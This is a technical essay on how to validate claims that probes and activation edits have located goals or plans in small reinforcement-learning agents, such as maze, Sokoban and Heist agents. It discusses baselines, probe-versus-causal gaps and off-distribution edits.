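# Validating causal claims from probes and activation edits in small reinforcement-learning agents

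## What it means to locate a goal inside a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program (the agent) by letting it act in an environment and rewarding certain outcomes. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The designer picks the reward, but nobody writes a goal into the network, so researchers have to find out after training what the agent heads for in unfamiliar situations. They can watch how it behaves, and they can also look inside the network for a part of the computation that represents the goal. Several groups have tried the latter on small agents that solve mazes and box-pushing puzzles.

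One of these agents plays a mouse looking for cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained it on randomly generated mazes in which the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they then put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still navigated well, but it ignored the cheese and ran to the corner. Its goal during training could have been the corner, the cheese, or some mixture of the two, because training never distinguished between them.

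### Goal misgeneralization in the maze agent

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Outside its training conditions, the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach. An agent that gets stuck or wanders at random has instead lost the skill. To separate the two failures, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward function R, so the probability of the path is an average over candidate reward functions, P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R). The second is that the agent is a "device", a policy with no goal, which gives P(τ | device). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and yet P(τ | agent) exceeds P(τ | device) on average. In a small grid world where they could compute both probabilities, a policy that went to the goal's old position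 was classed as an agent with probability 0.9999. For a policy that got lost when its starting square moved, that probability was 0.07.

Behaviour yields only a posterior over goals, P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R), and several goals can fit the same paths, which is a reason to look inside the agent. Langosco and colleagues met this problem in CoinRun, a platform game in which the training levels always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. "Go right" and "go to the wall" both explained why the agent later skipped coins placed elsewhere. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. This settled the choice between the two goals in favour of "go right", but the researchers had to think of both goals before they could test them.

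The maze network that later researchers opened is a less clear-cut case than the corner-running mouse. Langosco's group trained fifteen maze networks, the *n*-th with cheese at a random free square in the top-right *n*×*n* region, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, chose the one with *n* = 5. Running to the region was never enough to earn this network its reward, since the mouse still had to find the cheese once it got there. Its behaviour with freely placed cheese is mixed. Mini and colleagues looked at mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese parts from the path to the corner, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances were enough to predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy:

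- from the cheese to the corner, in a straight line;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.

The last of these still mattered after controlling for the number of steps, which is odd because the agent can only move through the corridors.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, each active in its own circumstances. In an earlier blog post about the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) go further, correcting their expectation that the network had a cheese goal and a corner goal. They had dismissed the exceptions, but in some mazes the mouse goes to neither place. "The agent's goal" may therefore not refer to a single goal, and researchers who report locating it should say which goal they mean, which for this network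 is nearly always the cheese.

The mouse's behaviour is not unusual. Langosco and colleagues found that enlarging the region where the cheese could appear during training made correct generalisation more likely, but the agent kept using location as a stand-in until the region was quite large. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features drove how the agents generalised, and goals learnt early could persist and influence later ones.

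### Policy, activation, channel, probe, edit

In a simple example, the mouse stands in the centre of an open three-by-three board, with the cheese on the square to its left. The network receives an image of the board and outputs a probability for each move, say 0.8 for left and 0.05 for right. Its rule for turning an observation into those probabilities is the *policy*.

The network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between the picture and the probabilities. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, the activations form grids called *channels*. Each cell in a channel corresponds roughly to a place on the board. Suppose one channel has a 2 in the cell for the left-hand square and roughly 0 in the others, and that when the cheese moves, the 2 moves with it.

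A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a chosen label, such as "cheese on this square", from activations. Information is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations better than suitable baselines can, such as a probe given only the raw picture. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical recipe. For each square of the board, the probe takes the square's 32 activations *g*, computes a score *w* · *g* for each possible label, using a separate weight vector *w* for each, and picks the label with the highest score. With five labels, the probe has 160 weights.

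An *activation edit* is any change to activations during a run, made by setting, adding, clamping or swapping values. On the toy board, a researcher could erase the 2 on the left and write a 2 on the right, leaving the picture unchanged, then run the rest of the network. If the probability of moving right rises from 0.05 to 0.7, the policy was using the information in the channel, because changing that information changed the actions in the way its content implies. Bush and colleagues add a probe's weight vector to the activations at one square, *g*′ = *g* + *w*, which pushes them towards the chosen label. In the real maze network, Mini and colleagues could often redirect the mouse by setting a single activation.

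A *goal-localization claim* is the claim that particular activations represent the goal the policy acts on. The toy result is not yet enough to support such a claim, though it may seem to be.

### The three agents

The maze network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At every step it receives a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze, which can be up to 25 squares across, and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. It has no memory between steps. Reaching the cheese earned it 10 points and ended the episode, and training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16×16 cells, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues found by eye that eleven of these channels track the cheese's position.

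The second environment is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move, with each pass called a "tick". Bush and colleagues trained their DRC on a symbolic 8×8 board, and it solves 97.3% of unseen levels of the same kind. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses another DRC, with 1.29 million parameters, trained on 10×10 images whose outer ring is always wall. The two groups' results therefore come from different networks, probes and levels, even where the labels they decode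 are nearly the same.

Sokoban has a drawback for studying goals because its targets are a fixed part of the puzzle. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post on a different agent, describes retargeting (sending the agent to a place of the researcher's choosing) as infeasible in Sokoban and uses Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, instead. Results from the DRC agents are evidence about plans, meaning the routes by which an agent intends to reach goals that don't move, but only indirect evidence about the goals themselves.

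The third agent plays Heist, which, like the maze, comes from the Procgen suite of procedurally generated games. It has to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open the matching locks, and then reach a gem. Its network is a smaller version of the maze network, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. Heist has several targets in one episode, so a researcher can study how the network switches from one to the next. Keys, like the cheese, can also make it unclear which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist into a game that rewarded only opening chests, and in levels with twice as many keys as chests, their agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

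### Four claims that are easy to run together

"We found the agent's goal" can mean any of the following:

- the goal's location is decodable from certain activations;
- editing those activations changes what the agent does;
- the edited activations carry the goal as such, and not a perceived object or the next move;
- those activations are everything the policy uses for that goal.

The list is ordered by ambition, and a later item does not always depend on an earlier one. Mini's group found its channels by looking at them and needed no probe before editing. But evidence for an early item gives little support to the later ones.

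Distance to the goal is easy to decode in a maze. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a probe that predicted this distance almost perfectly from a trained network's representation, with scores between 0.997 and 0.999. It did equally well from a fixed random scrambling of the input and from the goal's coordinates alone. In a given maze, the goal's position determines its distance from every other location, so any representation that preserves the position also contains the distance. A high probe score is therefore informative only when compared with a baseline. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw Sokoban board as a baseline, and the probes on the agent's activations did much better.

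A probe's accuracy and an edit's effect on behaviour are separate matters, as Taufeeque and colleagues state explicitly. One of their probes predicted which box the agent would move next with an F1 score of 74 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found). Edits based on that probe changed the agent's action as intended in only 5.5% of cases on average. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in a much larger system, a language model navigating a grid. Probes could decode the state of the grid, but swapping activations in a single layer did not easily steer the model.

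An edit that has the intended effect must still pass two checks. The values it writes should lie within the network's normal activation range, because a network can respond strongly to values it never produces on its own. The effect should also be specific to that edit, so a random edit of the same size, or one aimed at the wrong target, should not produce it.

Goal content is the hardest of the four to establish, and a study of a Sokoban agent shows why. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined each channel of the DRC network. Eight channels mainly mark where the targets, boxes or agent are. A much larger group marks the direction in which a box or the agent will later leave each square, which amounts to a plan. Eight more hold only the next action. When the researchers edited channels to make the agent choose a different move, edits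 to the next-action channels succeeded most often, in about 99% of attempts, compared with 86% for the box-movement channels. Yet the next-action channels carry the least information about any goal. Editing them works so well because they sit just before the output, so the size of an edit's effect is a poor guide to whether it changed a goal.

In the maze, by contrast, the risk is mistaking perception for a goal. The blog post describes the cheese channels as inputs that affect goal-oriented circuits by passing on the cheese's location. If that is right, moving the signal redirects the mouse without changing whatever makes cheese attractive, which lies further downstream. To tell whether a representation encodes the goal, the scene or the next action, a researcher has to find cases where the three predict different behaviour. Swapping in activations from another maze helps if the researcher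 states beforehand what should and should not change.

A claim of completeness means that the edited activations are all that the policy uses to seek the goal. If that were true, editing them should steer the agent as well as moving the cheese does. Mini and colleagues made that comparison, found that moving the real cheese worked better, and inferred that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not identified. All four claims are limited in generality, because an edit that works in one part of the maze, or on levels picked for the purpose, supports a claim only about that part or those levels.

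How much of this a researcher needs depends on the purpose. A reliable edit is enough to steer the mouse in familiar mazes. Predicting where the mouse will run in a maze unlike any it has seen requires goal content and something close to completeness, and such prediction was the original reason for looking inside the agent.

### Why an agent is harder to test than an image classifier

An image classifier's correct label ("dog") is fixed before the network sees the picture, and its answer doesn't affect which picture comes next, but an agent's actions change what it observes later. Editing one step can put the mouse on a square it would never have visited. A few steps later, the edited and unedited runs are processing different images, so a difference between them combines the edit's direct effect with the effects of those different images.

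The labels also depend on the policy. Bush and colleagues probe for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, which is known only after the episode ends. They define such a label as a function of the square, the board, the boards seen earlier in the episode and the agent's parameters. Further training changes the correct labels, so they collected fresh data for every training checkpoint they probed.

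The main probe data came from 3,000 episodes, which gave 106,600 transitions of 64 squares each, or nearly seven million labelled squares. But the squares along one planned route are labelled together, and the board is almost the same from one move to the next. The number of independent cases is therefore much closer to 3,000 than to seven million, so an error bar that treats every step or square as a separate trial will be far too narrow.

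## Information a probe can read but the policy does not use

Let S(h → y) be the held-out score of a probe that predicts label y from activations h, and let S(b → y) be the score of the same kind of probe on a baseline input b. The label is *decodable* from h, relative to b and the data used for both scores, if S(h → y) is clearly higher than S(b → y). This definition does not include the agent's actions.

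Whether the policy *uses* information in h depends on what the rest of the network does with h. The policy uses it if changing only that information from y to y′ makes the actions that suit y′ more probable in some stated set of situations. Real edits only approximate this change, so a failed edit doesn't rule out that the policy uses the information.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan causally represented if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model m can predict the agent's later actions a from its current activations z and the later state of the board s, so that a ≈ m(z, s). Second, changing z changes the later actions in a way that m still predicts. The first condition can hold without the second, even in a very small network.

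### A variable that no later weight reads

In a hypothetical maze, the cheese is either on the left (c = −1) or the right (c = +1), and the maze's corner is also either on the left (k = −1) or the right (k = +1). The network's hidden layer copies both values, h₁ = c and h₂ = k. Its output layer sets the probability of moving right to σ(0·h₁ + 2·h₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

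A probe on this layer predicts the cheese's side with 100% accuracy. But flipping h₁, which encodes that side, leaves the probability of moving right at 0.12 if the corner is on the left and 0.88 if it is on the right, because the weight on h₁ is zero. The mouse runs to the corner whatever the value of h₁, so h₁ has no effect on reward, and training on reward creates no pressure to remove the information.

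Correlations in the training data can also produce the opposite error. Suppose the cheese is always on the same side as the corner, as it was for the corner-running mouse. On such boards h₁ and h₂ are equal, so the linear probe for the cheese with the smallest weights splits them evenly, p = (½, ½). To flip this probe's output from −1 to +1 with the smallest possible change, the researcher adds 2 to both activations, taking them from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The probability of moving right jumps from 0.12 to 0.88. The policy therefore seems to use the cheese's position, but the edit affected it only through the activation for the corner. Boards with the cheese and the corner on opposite sides would expose the mistake, because the probe's output on them is 0.

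Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a real network, a vision transformer they had trained to count objects in pictures. The network keeps a vector for each patch of the picture and computes its answer from one extra summary vector. In the final layers, probes on the vectors for patches that contained objects recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy. Replacing those vectors with the ones for the same patches in a picture with a different count did not change the answer. These vectors are much like h₁, since little or nothing computed from them reaches the output.

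The middle layers showed the opposite mismatch. Probes on the object patches did poorly, yet swapping those patches changed the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. Huang and Chang checked this pattern on only 20 sets of images, and their network is not an agent. Even so, the result is a clear reason to treat a low probe score as poor evidence that a network doesn't use a piece of information.

### Why small convolutional agents carry so much

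Each cell in a convolutional layer depends on a small patch around the same place in the previous layer, so even an untrained network roughly preserves positions. Unless the maze network's filters cancel out the colour of the cheese, later layers will contain some trace of the cheese in roughly the right place, whether or not the policy uses it.

The Sokoban agent has even fewer points at which information could be lost. Its encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this grid feeds directly into each of the three recurrent layers. Every layer can therefore hold the positions of boxes and targets, even if they are not needed there.

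During training, the goal is also correlated with other features that a probe can read. The maze network always found its cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, so activations that represent only the corner are enough to narrow the cheese's location to at most 25 squares. In Heist, the keys come in a fixed order, so a probe can infer the next key from those still on the screen. In Sokoban, a box in a corridor one square wide can only move along the corridor, so the walls alone are enough to predict much about its next push.

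### What each probe baseline rules out

The most common baseline is the same probe trained on the raw observation. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues found that this baseline did much worse than probes on activations. They compared two sizes of probe for predicting both the agent's future steps and the box pushes. A 1×1 probe receives the activations at one square and has 160 weights, while a 3×3 probe also receives those of the eight neighbours and has 1,440. The matching baseline probes receive the symbols on the board instead of activations.

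Adding neighbouring squares to the input improved the baseline probes a lot but the activation probes very little. So neighbouring squares matter for predicting a push, and the network has already gathered their relevant information into the square's own activations. This makes it unlikely that the probe itself computed the future moves from the board layout.

A baseline probe on the raw observation is much less helpful when the label is visible. The cheese is in the picture, so a probe on the picture can find it, and a probe on the activations can do almost no better. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a blog post, describes a similar case with an agent that plays Craftax. Probes on the activations of a network with about 5 million parameters predicted the agent's candidate goals with high accuracy, but probes on the raw observation did equally well, because the agent's surroundings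 and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Adding the probes' weight vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The post concludes that the agent does not represent these goals explicitly, but the tie between the probes suggests only that the network has not made the goal information easier to read. A network computes its activations from its observations, so the activations can make some of the information in the observations easier to read but can't add to it. A policy could still make heavy use of information that was easy to read from the start. The failed edits are better evidence that the policy does not use this information, but they only test the particular directions that the probes found.

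A second baseline is the same architecture before training. It shows how much of a probe's score comes from convolution itself, which would preserve the cheese's position even with random weights. Bush and colleagues came close to this comparison by training new probes on checkpoints saved every million steps during the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training steps. The probes' scores rose early, and at 50 million steps they were still somewhat below those for the finished agent.

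That rise could also come from the labels, however. They are the agent's own future moves, and an agent that has barely begun to train moves erratically, so its moves are hard to predict from any activations. A cleaner test would pass boards from the fully trained agent's episodes through an untrained copy of the network, keeping the fully trained agent's moves as labels.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a third check, the control task, in 2019. The researcher invents labels that the network can't have learned and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. For example, the researcher might assign each distinct board a random direction and reuse it whenever that board comes up. A probe can only predict these labels by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the invented ones, so a probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on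 the invented ones has a selectivity of only 5 points.

Control tasks matter most for large probes, which can memorise more. A probe with 160 weights, trained on millions of labelled squares, can memorise little, but Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes on the whole grid, using 6,400 activations from each layer. High selectivity does not rule out that the activations merely copy the input. A probe could read h₁ in the toy network with excellent selectivity even though the policy does not use it.

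### Data from the agent's own play

A probe can also do well by relying on patterns in the agent's behavior. Researchers usually collect activations while the trained agent plays (*on-policy* data), and a competent agent visits some situations far more often than others. Testing the same network on episodes where something else chooses the moves gives *off-policy* data.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measures the difference between what a probe can read and what the policy uses. Its agents steer a hidden automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. In one task, the symbols are binary digits, and the machine's state is the remainder when the number formed so far is divided by 5. The agent chooses the digit on about half of the steps, and the digit is random on the others. The agent sees every digit but never the state, and it earns a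 reward only if the final number is divisible by 5.

Since the true state is known at every step, Allchin can score a probe by its *recovery*, (accuracy − m)/(1 − m), where m is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state. Recovery is 0 for a probe that does no better than this guess and 1 for a perfect probe. In the remainder task, recovery was 0.48 on the agent's own episodes and 0.26 on random play.

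The study also covered 153 randomly generated automata, with five training runs on each. With on-policy data, average recovery was below 0.5 for 106 of them. With data from random play, ten more fell below 0.5 and four rose above it. The agents' own play reached at least 93% of the states on average, so the difference came mostly from how often they visited each state and much less from states they never reached.

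In the maze, the equivalent would be to place the mouse on squares that its usual route avoids. If the labels describe future behaviour, the researcher also has to let the agent act from the new square and record what it does, because its moves in another episode would be the wrong labels.

Allchin also ran a preliminary test of the method on a small language model, and the results show why the model before reinforcement learning matters as a baseline. In a task with seven states, a probe scored 0.87 on that original model, against a chance level of about 0.14. Anyone who compared the trained model only with chance would have credited the training with information that was already there. In one run, the model's performance later collapsed to 6% of the best achievable reward, but the probe still scored 0.78, so the state remained easy to decode even though the policy no longer acted sensibly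 on it.

### An exercise in reading a probe table

Low scores need as much checking as high ones. For the Heist agent, linear probes on each layer predicted which object the agent was currently after and which direction it would move in:

| Layer | Current target (%) | Direction (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| First convolutional (conv1a) | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| conv2a | 96.6 | 42.7 |
| conv3a | 99.3 | 63.6 |
| conv4a | 97.6 | 51.7 |
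| First fully connected (fc1) | 87.5 | 62.9 |
| fc2 | 76.8 | 67.3 |
| fc3 | 20.4 | 21.1 |

The 20.0% in the first row is suspect because single channels in that layer did far better. Five of them identified the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. This casts doubt on the interpretation that the network works out its target between the first and second layers and that the later layers turn the target into a direction.

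A linear probe on a whole layer can set its weights on all but one channel to zero, so with the same labels and training data, its best fit can't be worse than that of a probe on one channel. The second layer, conv2a, receives its input through conv1a, so information decodable at 96.6% in conv2a must already be present in conv1a in some form. The 20.0% result for conv1a therefore points to a problem with the probe. The first layer normally has the finest grid and gives a probe the most weights to fit, so the probe may have failed to train or may have overfitted.

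The two sets of figures may also measure different things. Telling a blue key from everything else is easier than choosing among all possible targets, and a probe that always predicted "blue" would score 100% on the blue-key cases alone. Without the exact labels and base rates, we can't conclude from the single-channel figures that the layer separates all four objects cleanly. Even so, the jump from 20.0% to 96.6% is not evidence that target information first appears in the second layer.

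The bottom row is odd for a similar reason. If fc3 supplies the action probabilities, a probe on it should easily predict the agent's next move, but 21.1% is about what guessing would give. The high scores in the middle of the table also lack a raw-observation or untrained-network baseline. Since the keys left on the screen largely determine the current target, even a score of 99.3% may be weak evidence of how the network chooses where to go.

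### High scores and small effects in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues provide the clearest published separation between what a probe can read in these agents and what the policy uses. They tested four labels both ways. For each square, one probe predicted which direction a box would next leave it, and another predicted which direction the agent would next leave it. A third probe predicted the next target, and the fourth was the next-box probe discussed earlier, whose edits had weak effects. They then used each probe to edit the activations and counted how often the agent's action changed to match the edit.

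| Label | Probe score (F1) | Average causal effect (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 |

Their edit is more precise than adding a fixed vector. With probe weights p and a desired score α, it changes the activations h to

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖².

The edit is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the chosen label to α, and it does nothing if the score is already that high. For the direction probes, it also sets the scores of the competing directions to zero. The averages come from 24,000 cases. The researchers searched for the best α separately for each probe, so a poor choice of α is unlikely to explain the low figures.

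The agent-direction probe's F1 is about a sixth lower than the box-direction probe's, but its causal effect is a seventh as large. The next-box probe has a higher F1 than the agent-direction probe but a smaller causal effect. F1 scores for different labels are not strictly comparable, since some labels are rarer or harder to predict, but no reasonable adjustment would let a reader infer the causal effects from the F1 scores.

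The last row matters most for claims about goals. Of the four labels, the next target is closest to what people mean by the agent's current goal, and it does worst in both columns. Readers might still take an F1 of 54.3 for a discovery if they saw it alone, next to a picture of a level where the probe happened to be right. The edits give almost no evidence that this probe found something that steers the agent.

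The agent-direction result may arise because the agent's route is a by-product of its plan for the boxes. To push a box to the right, the agent has to stand to its left, so a probe could decode much of the route from the planned pushes. The policy might then act on the planned pushes without using a separate representation of the agent's path.

### Removing what the probe found

Another way to test whether a network uses decoded information is to delete that information and see whether performance drops. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) does this in a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles and 30×30 mazes. The network refines two internal states, one updated more often than the other, over up to 16 rounds. In the maze task, it outputs the whole grid with a path marked on it, so it doesn't move through the maze as an agent would.

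The network also trained differently from the maze and Sokoban agents. It learned from solved puzzles, and the training algorithm compared its answer with the correct one after every round. To save computation, the algorithm calculated weight changes from only the last update of each state within a round. Reinforcement learning trained only the small component that decides when to stop.

Rodrigues and Kang removed a probe's direction from the state z by replacing z with z − (z·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is the probe direction with length 1. In both Sudoku and mazes, the effects were small and about the same as those of removing random directions, even though many of the probes had scored around 90%.

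Probes predicted whether the network's current answer was a valid path with 95.7% accuracy from the slower state and 92.1% from the faster one. But about 92% of the network's final paths are valid, so a probe that always predicted "valid" would have done about as well as the one trained on the faster state. For this label, the faster state may have given the probe no useful information beyond the base rate.

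The network does depend on the states themselves. When the researchers set the slower state to zero in every round, the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which represent the activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the maze task, removing the 50 most active features lowered performance by 2.99 points, while removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.35. The information the network uses seems to be spread widely across the states.

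The effect of removing features depended heavily on the training method. Rodrigues and Kang trained two new Sudoku networks, one of them with gradients that ran through every update within a round. In that network, removing 50 features lowered accuracy on individual cells by about 30 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other, and the most active features were again no more important than random ones. They did not report removing probe directions from either network. It is an open question whether probes on an agent trained entirely by reinforcement learning would give the same result.

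### What a weak effect leaves open

None of these results proves that the network ignores the information. Many directions can separate the labels in a dataset, so the probe may have found one that the later layers don't use. Rodrigues and Kang trained the same maze probe five times to predict whether a square lay within five steps of the goal. Accuracy on the slower state was 84.9%, but the five weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06, barely above the 0.035 expected of random directions. Removing one of these vectors from a state of 512 numbers is nearly the same as removing a random direction, so we should expect a null result whether or not the network uses the information. The directions for walls and for the best path were much more stable, with average similarities of 0.79 and 0.77.

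Copies of the old information may also survive the edit. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the relevant box, target or agent stood at the time, and they suggest that the activations for other squares still contradicted the edit. Every layer also keeps receiving the encoded board, so the network could rebuild what the edit removed. When the researchers pushed the agent towards a worse plan and then stopped editing, it usually formed and followed a better one.

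The measure of behaviour may also be too coarse to show an edit's effect. When Rodrigues and Kang zeroed the slower state, the network's accuracy in labelling maze squares fell by only 0.8 points, because most squares are walls or floor that it only has to copy. The loss was 32.5 points when they checked whether the marked squares formed a valid path.

Finally, the policy may use the information only some of the time, and averaging over all steps will then dilute the effect. This was at least partly true of the agent-direction result in Sokoban. In their 2025 study of path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited individual channels, rather than probe directions, in the same trained network. Edits to the channels that mark the agent's future path succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier agent-direction probe. Both figures count a case as a success if the edit could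 induce any alternative move.

They explain that these channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that they had not limited the test to those steps. Suppose the agent walks freely on half of its steps, and the edit always works on those steps and never on the others. The edit's average success rate would then be 50%, although the channels fully control the agent when it walks freely. The real proportions could be quite different, and testing pushing and walking steps separately would reveal them.

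The earlier probe scores came from hard levels and the channel scores from medium ones, so the difference in levels may account for some of the gap. It is unlikely to account for most of it, because the probe's score for box movement, 82.5%, was close to the channels' 86% despite the same difference in levels. The explanation that the agent's route is a by-product of the box plan is therefore wrong, or at best true only while the agent is pushing. The 2024 result still holds for that probe's direction, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the network ignores its planned route.

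Any failed edit can be explained by saying that the edit or the test was inadequate. A researcher who wants to show that a policy does not use some information can make this explanation less plausible by checking that a fresh probe on the later layers no longer finds the old information after the edit, focusing the test on situations where the information ought to matter, and showing that the same procedure works on another variable in the same network. Taufeeque and colleagues met the last condition, since editing box directions changed the action about half the time, while the same procedure had little effect when applied to the next-target label. If edits keep failing under these conditions, the probe is the only evidence that the policy uses the information, and whoever claims that it does has the burden of proof.

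A successful edit shows that one network uses the decoded information, but other networks trained the same way may not. Allchin trained five agents in the same way on a task in which the digits had to end in 101, and the probes decoded the state well. Edits along the decoded direction changed the agent's choice as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases. These edits clearly outperformed random edits of the same size in three of the agents but did no better in the other two.

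## Edits that push activations outside their normal range

An edit can change behaviour exactly as predicted and still mislead if it works by putting the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Activations are *off-distribution* if the unedited network doesn't produce them, or doesn't produce them in that combination, on ordinary inputs. Training shaped how the later layers respond to normal activations but didn't directly shape how they respond to others. An off-distribution edit may therefore trigger a computation that plays no part in the agent's usual behaviour.

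Researchers have to say which inputs count as ordinary. Bush and colleagues tested their Sokoban agent on boards with extra boxes and targets, and even on boards with no agent on them. In the examples they show, the plans decoded from its activations still made sense. Such boards presumably produce some unfamiliar activations, so leaving the training range doesn't always break a network.

### Three ways to leave the normal range

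The simplest off-distribution edit sets an activation too high. If a channel in the maze network peaks at 3 in normal runs and a researcher writes 10 into one cell, the next layer receives an input unlike any from training. The best-known edit of this network sets one cell of channel 55 to +5.5, and its interpretation depends partly on how often the channel reaches that value in unedited runs.

An edit can also produce a combination of activations that never normally occurs, even though each value is within its normal range, so checking values individually would miss the problem. If a researcher moves the peak in one of the eleven cheese channels to another square, the other ten still mark the old square, and the layer's activations partly match one maze and partly match another.

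In a recurrent agent, small edits can build up over time. Bush and colleagues make their edits in the cell state, the memory that each layer carries forward. They repeat one part of the edit at every move of the episode and the other part until the agent or box has left by the chosen route. Suppose a cell keeps 90% of its contents at each tick (an invented figure). After the three ticks of one move it keeps 0.9³ ≈ 73%, so an edit of size 1 at every move adds up to

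1 + 0.73 + 0.73² + … = 1/(1 − 0.73) ≈ 3.7.

In a further experiment they repeated the edit at every tick, and by the same arithmetic the total would approach 10. The real total could be smaller or larger, because the edit also affects how much the cell keeps. By the tenth step, the activations can have moved much further than the strength of a single edit would suggest. The edit that Taufeeque and colleagues use avoids most of this problem, because it adds nothing once the probe's score reaches the chosen level.

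### Why swapping in ordinary values is not enough

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that copying activations from another run of the same network, or resampling, can still push activations outside their normal range, even though every copied value really occurred.

The simplest case has two activations. Suppose the pairs that the network produces for one class of input fill a disc with centre *c* and radius *r*. One run gives *c* + (*r*, 0) and another gives *c* + (0, *r*), both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate from the first run with the second coordinate from the second gives *c* + (*r*, *r*). This point is √2·*r* from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge.

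This is the worst case for a swap between two points. If the natural points are spread evenly over the disc, only about one random swap in ten lands outside it. Other shapes can have the same problem. Grant and colleagues prove that a set of activations is safe under every possible swap only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates can take. A convex set, one with no dents or holes, meets this condition only if it is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. The natural activations of the eleven cheese channels are nothing like such a box, because knowing the value of one channel makes the others much easier to predict.

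Grant and colleagues also tested three common editing methods on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping values along learned directions. All three moved activations further from natural ones than natural samples were from each other. Grant and colleagues state that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because some departures are harmless.

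### Harmless and pernicious departures

If the next layer multiplies the activations *h* by a matrix *W*, then any change *v* with *Wv* = 0 leaves the result unchanged, since *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. Such changes form the *null-space* of *W*. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later part of the network, ψ, and any set *X* of natural activations. Their *behavioural null-space* contains every change *v* for which ψ(*x* + *v*) = ψ(*x*) for all *x* in *X*. An edit within this space, however large, doesn't affect a claim about what ψ computes overall. It can still alter steps inside ψ, so it may undermine a claim about a particular layer or channel there.

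A departure is *pernicious*, in their terms, if it switches on a part of the network that is silent in normal runs. The awkward case is one where the silent part then produces just the behaviour that the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues build a small network in which this happens. Four activations feed three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- *u*₁ = 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5
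- *u*₂ = *h*₂ − 0.5
- *u*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

The network outputs "A" if the outputs of *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ add up to more than zero. Natural A inputs give the activations (1, 0, 1, 0), which switch on *u*₁, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which switch on *u*₂. Natural B inputs give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which switch on none of the three. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average A activations minus the average B activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs "A". But *u*₁ and *u*₂ stay at zero, and the whole effect comes from *u*₃, which no natural input switches on.

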